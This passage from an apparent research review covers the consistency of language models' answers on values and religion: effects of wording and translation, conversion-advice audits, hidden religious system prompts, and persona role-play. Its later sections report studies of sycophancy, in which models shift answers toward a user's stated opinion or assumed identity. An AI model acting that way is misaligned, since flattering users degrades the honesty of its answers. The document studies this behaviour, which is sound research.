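Finally, they asked the same two models to write something, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral's model did the same on 23, and neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. If the answers were random, we would expect changes in both directions, so the format seems to influence the answers. This could be because a list of options encourages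 agreement or because writing an opinion piece encourages disagreement.

The order and labels of the options can matter even more than the wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier experiment in which a driverless car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups, and the model picks "Case 1" or "Case 2". The earlier study had concluded that models share many human preferences, such as saving the larger group. When Oh and Demberg replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)" for a small Llama 2 model, almost all its preferences reversed. They also found that choosing "Case 1" in the original scenarios saved the larger group about three times out of four, so a model that favoured "Case 1" regardless of its content would have appeared to prefer saving more people.

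Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tried 16 versions of each prompt on four models. The largest, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, gave the same answer to all 16 in only 12.61% of scenarios, and the other three did so in at most 1.28%. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6. The models were highly accurate across the different prompts when the choice was easy, with one option killing people and the other killing nobody.

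*Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) first tested whether models changed their answers when the same question was repeated. Four models with 7 to 9 billion weights answered each question ten times. One set of questions described 40 people and asked how similar the model was to each, on a six-point scale. The other set had 1,613 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The table gives the share of questions on which the model's answer changed at least once.

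| Model | Six-point questionnaire | Choice of two actions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

GLM4-9B scores very poorly in one column and perfectly in the other. Du and colleagues suspect that the number of options partly explains the difference, and a six-point scale does offer more ways to change an answer slightly. Mistral-7B never changed its answer to an identical questionnaire item, but it kept only about a fifth of its original answers after minor changes to the prompt. Consistent answers to a repeated question therefore don't show that a model will answer the same way when the question is reworded. Llama-3-8B tended to pick the second option regardless of its content, so it chose the same action less than half the time when the order changed.

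The models were even less consistent when they wrote free text. Mistral-7B took the same stance in all ten texts for only 10% of the questionnaire items. In a separate task, a second copy of the model argued against the first copy's choice, and Llama-3-8B switched its choice after one round in 91.9% of the scenarios. These switches may have been revisions in response to the argument rather than drift.

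*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording also changed whether a model answered correctly on up to about 23% of factual and mathematical questions. A reversal on euthanasia may therefore come from a general weakness in handling language rather than special uncertainty about morals.

### Changing the language

A translation changes the wording of a question but is supposed to keep its meaning. Swiss referenda are good material for testing whether models answer consistently across translations, since the government publishes official booklets on each national referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine leading models the summaries for 48 referenda and asked for a yes or no at temperature 0. The questions were political, though one concerned a ban on covering the face.

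OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 93.8%. Four other models scored between 77% and 83%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 58.3%, and Mistral Large scored 50%. Random yes-or-no answers would match in all four languages on about one vote in eight. Mistral Large voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Counting those refusals as "no" would lower the Romansh figure to about 48%.

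Another possible explanation for GPT-5.4's high figure is that the model memorized the referendum results from news reports, which would lead it to give the same answer in every language without having a view of its own. Its German answers matched the actual results 97.9% of the time. Barmettler compared votes held before and after the models' release dates and found no significant difference, but the two models for which he gives figures had only eight later votes each.

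Two studies suggest that models don't take on the typical opinions of people who speak the language of the question. German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss often vote differently, but Barmettler found no correlation between their disagreements and how the models' answers changed from German to French. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) surveyed models and people on whether medical answers should be the same everywhere or adapted to the country. German medical professionals favoured uniform answers more than their American counterparts did, but models favoured them less when asked in German than in English. The survey instructed the models to answer as particular professionals, which may have affected the result.

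Moore and colleagues found larger models relatively consistent across translations too. They had no human figure for comparison, because few people could take the same survey in four languages. None of these language tests included a question about whether God exists. A question about faith would also be harder to translate, since the ordinary word for God in one language may carry assumptions that its nearest equivalent in another lacks.

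### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. The instability is worst in models with 7 to 9 billion weights, while Moore and colleagues limit their favourable conclusion to larger ones. Newer models may be more stable still. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict for both wordings in at least nine of the ten scenarios, with and without hidden reasoning. With so few scenarios, though, the true rates could be about 20 percentage points lower.

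Researchers also differ over how to treat a model that won't choose, so size and age don't explain everything. The imaginary model from the first section begins its replies to "Do you believe in God?" with "As an AI" 67% of the time, "No" 24% and "Yes" 9%. A survey that reads only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" would report that it answers "No" 73% of the time. That figure is correct if the model has to pick one, but it leaves out the "As an AI" reply that most users would see.

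Dropping refusals can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Barmettler's rule does not count it as a contradiction when a model votes no in German and refuses in Romansh. His ninth model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98% of the short German questions and 54% of the Romansh ones, so he left it out of the comparison. It refused only 13% of the German questions when given the whole booklet. If a refusal counts as a position, Gemini's position changed more than that of any model in the results table.

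*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choice because a fixed format lets researchers compare many models in the same way. It also cites earlier work in which models leaned in the same direction on several different tests. Barmettler's results weaken the second argument. On Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire about general policy proposals, 66 models leaned left of centre. On the referenda, most of the leading models agreed more with centre and centre-right parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it would vote. Forced choice may rank models reliably on one questionnaire without showing how they would answer other questions.

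Surveys also differ in whether researchers take one answer or many. At temperature 0 a model gives only its most likely answer, so a small shift from 51% "agree" to 49% looks like a complete reversal. Röttger and colleagues tested at this setting, while Moore and colleagues used the probabilities themselves and would have recorded almost no change. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Libovický asked four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values, and unlike the other surveys here, put the whole questionnaire into one conversation.

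When Libovický averaged many sampled runs in which Mistral's model justified each answer before giving it, the model's mean squared difference from American respondents was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When he used only the most likely text, the difference rose to 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran. The close match was partly misleading because people's answers to different questions tend to be related. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger public role may also hold traditional views about mothers and work. Libovický compared these patterns and found that the same model, under the settings that gave the best average match, was further from Americans than any two of the countries he examined were from each other.

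Repeating the same prompt many times also shows how much a model's answers vary by chance. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 20 answers to each of 150 open-ended prompts from 42 models. Answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, and answers to reworded prompts 0.781, so rewording added only a little variation. But these scores don't measure agreement, because two essays about prayer may share most of their vocabulary and reach opposite conclusions.

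Finally, the studies differ in how strictly they define "consistent". Oh and Demberg found that Llama 3.1 gave the same answer to all 16 prompts in only 12.61% of scenarios. Yet in the same experiment, with the original labels, an average change to the prompt left about 84% of the model's answers the same. Du and colleagues' test is similarly strict, because a single different answer in ten counts as a change. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time would fail that test on about 40% of questions.

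Averages over a whole questionnaire can hide changes in individual answers. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, both models stayed in the "libertarian left" quarter of the political map under all ten wordings, even though they gave contradictory answers to many individual propositions. Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held with different prompts and orders of options, but a score averaged over 1,498 questions can stay the same despite many reversals if they cancel out. A stable average therefore doesn't show that a chatbot's answer to a single question about God would stay the same if the question were reworded.

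### How far a survey resembles a conversation

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "strongly agree" and "disagree". A user who is thinking of leaving her church is more likely to describe her situation and ask what to do. Audits of religious advice come closer to testing this. A model's values might also show in a wedding speech or lesson plan it writes, even if nobody asks its opinion. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in the setting that matters and limiting any claim about a model's values to that setting. Their own free-text prompts are closer to ordinary use, but the researchers still told the model to take a clear side.

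Researchers also usually query the model through an API rather than the public chatbot, so a user who copies a survey question word for word may still ask it in a different context.

Asking each question in a new conversation isolates the effect of wording but does not measure the effect of earlier turns. The invented model with the strongly weighted neutral assistant could give almost the same answer to a hundred rewordings of the bare question, even though three messages about prayer reversed its answer. Moore and colleagues warn that long conversations may change a model's behaviour dramatically, in ways that cannot be predicted from their single questions.

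## Audits of what models say about religion

The value surveys included only a handful of questions about religion. A few researchers have tested the subject directly by having models continue texts about believers, advise people who are thinking of changing religion, or answer everyday questions about grief and guilt. These tests measure how a model treats religions in its output, rather than what it believes, and whether that treatment is consistent enough to count as a default.

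### Early tests for prejudice

The first of these results to attract wide attention concerned GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. In 2021, Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou had it continue texts that mentioned members of a religious group. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of the continuations about Muslims referred to terrorism, assault or other violence, compared with 5% to 15% when the same prompt named Jews, Christians, Buddhists or another group. The result shows how strongly GPT-3 associated Islam with violence, though the model wasn't giving an opinion, since the researchers hadn't asked for one.

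Later fine-tuning corrected the most obvious cases. In 2022 Babak Hemmatian and Lav Varshney found that corrected models still showed the bias when a prompt used common Muslim names, so the correction depended partly on how the prompt identified the person.

Models can also refuse to discuss some religions more often than others. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study of six religions in which Llama and Mistral models stereotyped Eastern religions and refused unusually often when the subject was Judaism or Islam. A model that discusses Hinduism freely but declines to discuss Islam isn't neutral, even if each refusal looks cautious on its own.

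### Advice about changing religion

Israelsen and colleagues looked for a subtler kind of unevenness. Most of them work at Brigham Young University, a Latter-day Saint institution that has formed a consortium with Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva to test how AI represents religion. The consortium's papers had not been through formal peer review by September 2026, according to Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*

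The researchers chose 14 identities: Catholic, Evangelical Protestant, Mainline Protestant, Sunni, Shiite, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh, Jewish, Bahá'í, Latter-day Saint, Jehovah's Witness, atheist and agnostic. For each of the 182 possible moves from one identity to another, they wrote a message from a user who has held the first identity all their life, now feels drawn toward the second, and asks what the model thinks. Twenty models from eight developers answered each message once, for a total of 3,640 answers.

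The test depends on swapping the user's current religion with the one that attracts them. xAI's Grok 4.20 told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that they didn't need to abandon Catholicism to meditate, and warned against "spiritual tourism". It told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that it was brave to listen to the feeling, which might be "what Christians call grace". Both answers advised the user not to rush.

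An LLM judge, a language model that scores answers against a written rubric, rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. It gave Grok's two answers a 2 and a 7. The judge was OpenAI's GPT 5.4, which the researchers picked from six candidates because it agreed best with itself and with the others. It was also one of the twenty models tested, so it scored its own answers too. Israelsen and colleagues told the judge in the rubric that it was looking for bias, and they acknowledge that this may have affected its scores.

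To check the judge, six people rated 28 answers, four for each of the seven scores. The agreement between the judge and the people's average was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 88% of the individual comparisons were within one point. But the judge's scores were more extreme than the people's. The people gave an average of 6.0 to the four answers that the judge scored 7, and 3.1 to the four that it scored 2. Israelsen and colleagues call any answer with a score of 1, 2, 6 or 7 strongly persuasive. Of the 16 such answers in the sample, only seven had an average of at least 6 or at most 2 from the people, so the study's counts of strongly persuasive answers are probably too high.

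The judge also rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers 0.8 points higher than the people did. The researchers attribute this to Gemini's habit of suggesting that users combine two religions, which they say the people found more encouraging than the judge did. But that would make the people's ratings higher than the judge's. When Gemini called a Hindu's move to the Bahá'í faith a harmonious evolution, the people rated the answer 5.7 and the judge rated it 7.

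### Measuring support and asymmetry

The study's two main measures start from the same pair of averages. For each identity r, $J_r$ is a model's average score when the user wants to join it, and $L_r$ is the average when the user wants to leave it. With R identities, the formulas are:

$$\text{Supportiveness} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(J_r + L_r - 8\right), \qquad \text{Asymmetry} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left|J_r - L_r\right|$$

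The 8 is twice the neutral score of 4. Supportiveness is positive if the model tends to encourage changes of religion and negative if it tends to discourage them. Asymmetry is zero if the model treats joining and leaving alike for every identity.

Here are invented scores for a model tested on three identities. Each row shows the identity the user would leave, and each column shows the one they would join.

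| | To Catholic | To Buddhist | To agnostic | Average for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Catholic | – | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| From Buddhist | 5 | – | 6 | 5.5 |
| From agnostic | 7 | 5 | – | 6.0 |
| Average for joining | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | |

For Catholics, the scores for joining and leaving add up to 10, which is 2 above 8. The total is also 2 above for Buddhists and 3 above for agnostics, so Supportiveness is 7/3, or about 2.3. The gaps between joining and leaving are 2, 1 and 1, so Asymmetry is 4/3, or about 1.3. This model encourages most changes but favours Catholicism.

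Every score in the table counts once toward joining and once toward leaving. The two sets of averages therefore have the same total, and the differences between joining and leaving add up to zero. Catholics are at +2, so the differences for the other two identities must add up to −2. A model can't favour some identities on this measure without disfavouring others, even if it describes them all warmly.

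Asymmetry also can't fall below zero, so chance alone raises it. If a perfectly even-handed model's scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, we would still expect an Asymmetry of about 0.3 with 14 identities and one answer per pair. Israelsen and colleagues report that every model showed some asymmetry, but whether the same identities are favored across models is more informative.

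### Which identities the models favoured

Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism had the highest average scores for joining minus leaving across the twenty models, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism had the lowest. All twenty models agreed on the direction for only two of the fourteen identities, favouring Catholics and disfavouring Jehovah's Witnesses. If each model's direction were a coin toss, all twenty would favour a given identity about one time in a million. The models learned from overlapping text, so their results aren't independent, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the agreement.

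The models disagreed too much about nine identities for the researchers to report a common tendency. Buddhism looks balanced on average only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and two others strongly disfavoured it. The answer someone gets about becoming a Buddhist will therefore depend on which chatbot they ask.

Israelsen and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores came from each source.

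| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The two religions | 30.2% |
| The model | 14.8% |
| Differences between models in how they treated particular religions | 21.1% |
| Everything else | 34.0% |

The religion the user wanted to join accounted for 17.9 points of the 30.2%, and the one the user wanted to leave accounted for 12.3. The last row mixes chance with a model's reaction to one particular pair, and the two can't be separated with only one answer per pair. The two rows that involve the model add up to about 36%, which the researchers think is too much to have come from raw pretraining text alone, so they suspect post-training. This is plausible because the companies draw on much of the same text, but it remains an inference.

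Of the models tested, Anthropic's discouraged changes of religion on average, and all the others encouraged them. The encouragement may partly be sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user seems to want, because every user in the test was leaning toward the new religion. If sycophancy added a point to every one of a model's scores, its Supportiveness would rise but its Asymmetry would stay the same.

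Grok 4.20 had by far the highest Asymmetry, and for every identity, the judge rated more than 20% of its answers strongly persuasive. Of the six models that the researchers examined closely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the identities most alike. Yet the four answers that scored 1 in the human check all came from Sonnet and warned people against becoming Jehovah's Witnesses. The answers mentioned failed prophecies, deaths after refused blood transfusions, and families that cut off members who leave.

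Those warnings show why asymmetry isn't necessarily prejudice. If one religion shuns former members and another doesn't, joining them carries different risks, and an adviser who gave the same answer about both would omit that difference. Some religions don't accept new members. Israelsen and colleagues therefore decline to say whether the asymmetries amount to bias. They consider it coherent to encourage all changes of religion or to urge caution about all of them, but are concerned about models that encourage changes for some religions and urge caution for others.

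In an interview with Sinai and Synapses, David Wingate, the consortium's academic lead, calls the models' treatment of Jehovah's Witnesses unfair because anyone could list grievances against any religion. He guesses that the models absorbed hostile commentary from the internet, and that developers who had worked to remove prejudice against Jews and Muslims never checked for prejudice against Jehovah's Witnesses. His objection is strongest if models omit comparable drawbacks when they discuss other religions. To test that, researchers would have to compare the models' warnings with the facts about each religion, but the seven-point score measures only how encouraging an answer is.

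### Why agnosticism ranked both high and low

Press reports of the study disagree about agnosticism. Christianity Daily reported that the models endorsed it more than any other identity, while Axios, in *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), listed it among the identities they were biased against. The two outlets seem to have used different measures. Christianity Daily describes how often the models encouraged users to adopt an identity, whereas Israelsen and colleagues rank identities by support for joining minus support for leaving. They found that the models supported people who wanted to become atheists or agnostics, but gave more support to those who wanted to stop being one.

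The invented table shows the same pattern. The model encourages people to become agnostics (5.0, against 4.5 for Buddhists) but encourages agnostics to leave even more strongly (6.0), giving agnosticism a net score of −1. Models seem to encourage movement both into and out of agnosticism, so it would be misleading to say simply that they favour or disfavour it. The endorsement percentages in Christianity Daily are best left aside because they don't appear in the text of the paper, and the article refers to 14 models while the paper tested 20.

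Another of the study's measures can make models seem to disagree about agnosticism more than they do. It adds the distances of the joining and leaving scores from 4, then gives the total a plus sign if joining scored higher and a minus sign if leaving did. The invented agnostic scores of 5 for joining and 6 for leaving give −3, but swapping them gives +3. On this measure, Grok 4.20 has large positive values for atheists and agnostics, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has negative values of similar size. The two models may really disagree, or both may encourage both joining and leaving, with a slightly different balance.

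### Repeats and rewording

A single score from the main experiment is weak evidence, because the same model might well score a point or two differently on a second try. The averages are more reliable, since each model's joining score for an identity is based on 13 answers. Israelsen and colleagues also plot six models' results over ten runs and describe the variation between runs as low.

A smaller experiment tested the effect of rewording the prompts, using three models, four identities (Catholic, Jewish, Jehovah's Witness and atheist) and three answers to each prompt. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wasn't among the twenty in the main experiment. The prompts varied in whether the user had decided to convert or only felt drawn to it, whether they had followed their old religion for life or never made it central, and whether they said their family would support any choice. These changes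 shifted the scores, but the scores for each identity stayed in their own region of the graph.

This is better evidence of stability than most of the value surveys provide, because the models wrote free text, so a forced choice between labels can't explain the result. But the four identities include the most and the least favoured of the fourteen, whose scores would stay apart even if they moved quite a lot. Some of the variations also changed more than the wording, since a supportive family is relevant to whether someone should convert.

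### When models leave religion out

The consortium's second study tests whether models mention religion at all. Wingate and colleagues collected 343 questions that don't refer to religion but are about subjects that religions teach a lot about, such as how to forgive someone or support a mother who has lost her child. They took 205 from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the other 138 from Latter-day Saint materials, a group of Jewish technologists, and researchers at Baylor and Notre Dame.

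They also surveyed 1,125 American adults. Each read ten of the questions and rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The typical rating was about 3, or "maybe".

The benchmark keeps 150 of the 343 questions. Twenty-seven models answered each question once, with an empty system prompt, and an LLM judge checked the answers for any mention of religion, including a passing reference to a pastor or to prayer. On average, 8.4% of the answers contained one. On the question of what to do after a year of many mistakes, people's expectations scored 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the models scored 0.04.

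But Wingate and colleagues chose the 150 questions from the original 343 because they had the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and models' answers. Suppose people expect religion in 50% of answers to every question, while models mention it in 40% of answers to half the questions and never in answers to the rest. The average gap is 30 percentage points overall, but 50 points on the worse half. The selection makes sense for a benchmark meant to track whether future models improve, but the gap on the 150 questions overstates the gap on the original 343. The 343 weren't a neutral sample either, because the researchers had two language models filter out WildChat questions for which religion probably wouldn't be an important part of a strong answer.

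GPT-5 was one of the two filters and later one of the 27 models tested. A model can evidently judge that religion belongs in a good answer when asked to sort questions that way, yet models rarely mention religion when they answer. So the omission is probably not a simple failure to see the connection, though this evidence is indirect. Wingate and colleagues suggest that models treat religion as a philosophical subject rather than a practical resource, and so mention it when someone asks what happens after death but not when someone asks how to save a marriage.

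The paper is inconsistent about grief, an important part of that explanation. Its abstract lists grief among the practical subjects on which models seldom mention religion, but its results section lists it among the subjects on which they mention religion most. The figures Axios published match the results section.

Comparing people with models is difficult even without the selection. The survey asked people about a conversation between "two ordinary people", and someone might expect a friend to mention prayer but not want a chatbot to. Wingate and colleagues say the two scales are not directly comparable. The correlation they calculated over all 343 questions is better evidence that models don't bring up religion where Americans expect it, because the selection doesn't affect it. It was 0.257, so people's expectations account for only about 7% of the variation in how often models mentioned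 religion.

The judge may also have missed some mentions. One of the paper's examples of an answer with no religious content ends by recommending "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". In another example, a model gives the age of the universe as 13.8 billion years and doesn't mention creation. Many religious users would be satisfied with that answer.

Grok 4.20 stood out here too, mentioning religion more than the other models did. In the interview, Wingate suggests that other companies' post-training may have suppressed something that comes naturally from the training text, although he has no evidence that anyone did this deliberately. Alternatively, he says, the difference may have no cause that outsiders could identify. It isn't surprising that Grok also had high Asymmetry, because a model that says more about religion has more opportunities to treat religions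 differently.

### Advice, abstention and belief

The conversion results don't show which religions models believe in. A teacher of comparative religion may help a student become a Catholic without being Catholic, and a devout Catholic may advise a friend to wait. The ranking also wouldn't make sense as a set of beliefs, because the religions that lead it, Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, contradict one another about God and revelation.

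One answer was a profession of faith. When an agnostic user felt drawn to the Latter-day Saints, DeepSeek v3.1 replied as a member of the church, saying "we believe in continuing revelation" and suggesting that the Holy Spirit might be inviting the user to learn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same message by calling the move a large leap and recommending a talk with former members. Persona selection easily explains DeepSeek's reply, and the model might have replied as a Muslim to a user drawn to Islam. The reply is therefore very poor evidence that the model holds Latter-day Saint beliefs.

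Other models said they weren't trying to influence the user but still leaned one way. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick told a Jehovah's Witness who was drawn to the Latter-day Saints that it was there to inform, "not to influence your beliefs", but it also suggested reading the Book of Mormon and talking to church leaders. On the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, the people gave this answer 4.5 and the judge gave it 5, both on the encouraging side. A model's claim to have no opinion therefore doesn't establish how it will treat a religion. The scale also can't distinguish a model that declines to comment from one that argues both sides equally well, because both should get a 4.

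A researcher would have to ask a model directly about its own faith to measure its stated view. The model's advice would also be worth testing, because a model that always says it has no religion might still steer its users on religious questions.

Both studies used a blank context, so they can show a repeatable default, such as caution about Jehovah's Witnesses or silence about prayer, but not whether that default persists when the context includes information about the user. Wingate calls the lack of context a very severe limitation and compares it to asking a librarian for something on grief when the librarian knows nothing about you. The consortium plans to add context in its next phase. While preparing the questions, Wingate tried a few variations on his own, asking first as a Latter-day Saint and then as a Buddhist whether to end an affair, but he doesn't say how the answers differed.

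## Experiments that assign an identity to the model or the user

Researchers add a sentence to the prompt saying, for example, that the model is a Christian or that the user is a Muslim, to find out how much the answers depend on these identities. If the sentence gives the model a religion, its answers should change, because the sentence is an instruction to answer as a follower of that religion. A change is harder to interpret when the sentence describes the user, because the new answer may be better advice or may only match what the user is assumed to want to hear.

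### Detecting a hidden religious instruction

A company can give its chatbot a religion in the system prompt. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) tested whether an outsider could detect this from the chatbot's answers alone. They started with neutral prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" and made a second version of each by adding a short statement of faith. One addition told the model it was a Christian who believed in the divinity of Jesus and the truth of the Bible.

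Their audit uses general questions about religion, which they had GPT-4o write. The auditor puts each question to the chatbot several times, saves the answers, and does the same again later. A separate program, called a sentence-embedding model, turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. The auditor averages the vectors in each batch and compares the two averages, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, by their cosine similarity:

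$$s = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\lVert \mu_1 \rVert \, \lVert \mu_2 \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the averages point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. Even an unchanged chatbot will score slightly below 1, because it samples its answers. To test how low the score could fall by chance alone, the program pools the two batches of answers to each question, shuffles them, splits them into two new batches and recalculates the score. If it does this 1,000 times and only three of the shuffled scores are as low as the real one, the p-value is 0.003. Kröger and Barkett report a change when the p-value is below 0.05.

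The experiment included 100 comparisons for each of three models. In 77 of these, the second prompt contained a religious addition, and in the other 23 it was the same as the first.

| Model | Religious prompts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |

One false alarm in 23 is about what a threshold of 0.05 should produce. A weekly audit would produce two or three false alarms a year even if the chatbot never changed.

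The task was fairly easy because the prompts were short and didn't tell the model to hide its faith. The audit also classified all 50 comparisons correctly when Kröger and Barkett used xAI's much longer system prompt for Grok 4, but they wrote only one altered version of that prompt, with a conservative Christian worldview.

A positive result shows that the answers have changed, but not how. Kröger and Barkett mention earlier work in which typing errors in a system prompt were enough to trigger the test, so someone still has to read the answers to find out whether they have become more Christian or just longer. The audit would also miss a religious instruction present from the start, since it only compares later answers with earlier ones.

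### How well a model plays a believer

A model that answers as a Christian when told to has followed an instruction. The instruction affects only the context, so it can't have changed the model's default view. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) provides an extreme example of this. Guan asked models how likely it was that spirits had caused various events in a fictional village, such as a recurring fever. Answering as itself, Meta's Llama 3.3 gave these explanations an average of 0.3 out of 100. When Guan told it to answer as a lifelong resident of a village where people believe in spirits, the average was 62.8.

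Role-play can still show how accurately a model portrays believers. Guan compared six models with 1,004 people, most of them American Christians, from an earlier study. Those people had rated their confidence in a religious or scientific belief they held from 1 to 7. They then rated how confident they would be if a trusted expert who shared the belief said it was "a mystery" how it worked. Guan put each person's demographic details and attitudes into the system prompt and had the models answer as that person.

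| | Religious belief: initial confidence | Change after "a mystery" | Scientific belief: initial confidence | Change after "a mystery" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.39 | −0.61 | 5.93 | −1.13 |
| Models playing them | 5.08 to 5.49 | −0.25 to +0.09 | 5.27 to 6.02 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

The models' initial ratings of faith were close to those of real believers, but the models held to their stated faith more firmly. The initial ratings alone would therefore have made them look like good substitutes for people. Guan suggests that religious writing may have taught the models to treat mystery as a respectable answer, or that post-training may have taught them not to challenge anyone's faith. The models don't avoid expressing doubt about religion in general, though. When they answered as themselves, their average confidence in the same beliefs was only 2.10 to 3.38.

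In another of Guan's experiments, people gave vague New Age statements more credit when they were attributed to a scientist than to a spiritual leader. Models playing those participants rated the two speakers equally or preferred the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, all six models preferred the scientist. The models seem to have matched each speaker with the kind of language expected of them, although there were only two statements of each kind.

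*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) calls a related failure "self-sycophancy", in which a model conforms to its own stereotype of a persona instead of reasoning from the information it has. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played supporters of a political party, it followed the stereotype that partisans are hostile to the other side. A researcher who tells a model to answer as a Catholic may likewise learn what the model associates with Catholics, which is useful but can't replace surveying Catholics themselves.

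### How training can reward agreement

Models also respond to the user's identity, partly because of sycophancy. Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced the best-known early tests of sycophancy in 2022. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) describes each prompt in these tests as giving a user's identity and position on a subject in philosophy, politics or language technology, then asking a question about that subject.

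Researchers still use these tests, but the simplest way of scoring them can mistake a model's fixed views for sycophancy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) counts an answer as sycophantic if it matches the user's. Its sample of 300 political questions had 159 liberal users and 141 conservative ones, so a model that always gave the liberal answer would count as sycophantic 53% of the time without adapting to anyone. It is better to ask the same question with opposite identities, or with none, and see whether the answer changes.

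In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran similar comparisons on five assistants. The assistants judged the same argument more favourably if the user claimed to like it. On factual questions, a model's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure.

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including how truthful they were and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

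$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \cdots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. If the answers differed only in that A matched the user's beliefs, and this feature had a weight of 0.24, people would prefer A about 56% of the time instead of 50%. No single feature changed the preference rate by more than about six percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the strongest effects.

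Because developers train models on people's choices between answers, even a slight preference for agreement can make a model more sycophantic. But people also favored truthful answers. When Sharma and colleagues applied increasingly strong selection to answers, using the preference model that helped train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

Agreeing with a user is also sometimes justified, which complicates the explanation further. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked at the same dataset and two others, and used an LLM to judge whether each user's claim was valid. In the original dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. This difference of about 10.6 percentage points was often largest where the LLM judged the user's claim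 valid.

Whether people preferred the more agreeable answer also depended on who was choosing. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, favoured agreement by 23.4 points. Participants in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study diverse values, favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

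### Identity without an opinion

A model may agree with a user's opinion without being told what it is. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on news items about 450 political issues. Some prompts described the user's political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", without giving an opinion on the issue, while others gave the user's opinion but nothing about their identity. Three LLM judges scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

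The table shows how much further right each model's comments were for right-leaning users than for left-leaning ones.

| Model | When told only the user's group | When told only the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's answers moved toward the position it associated with the user's group but away from the opinion a user expressed. A test that used only stated opinions would have made Kimi look independent. Across all 13 models, those that responded more to identity tended to respond less to opinion (rank correlation −0.76).

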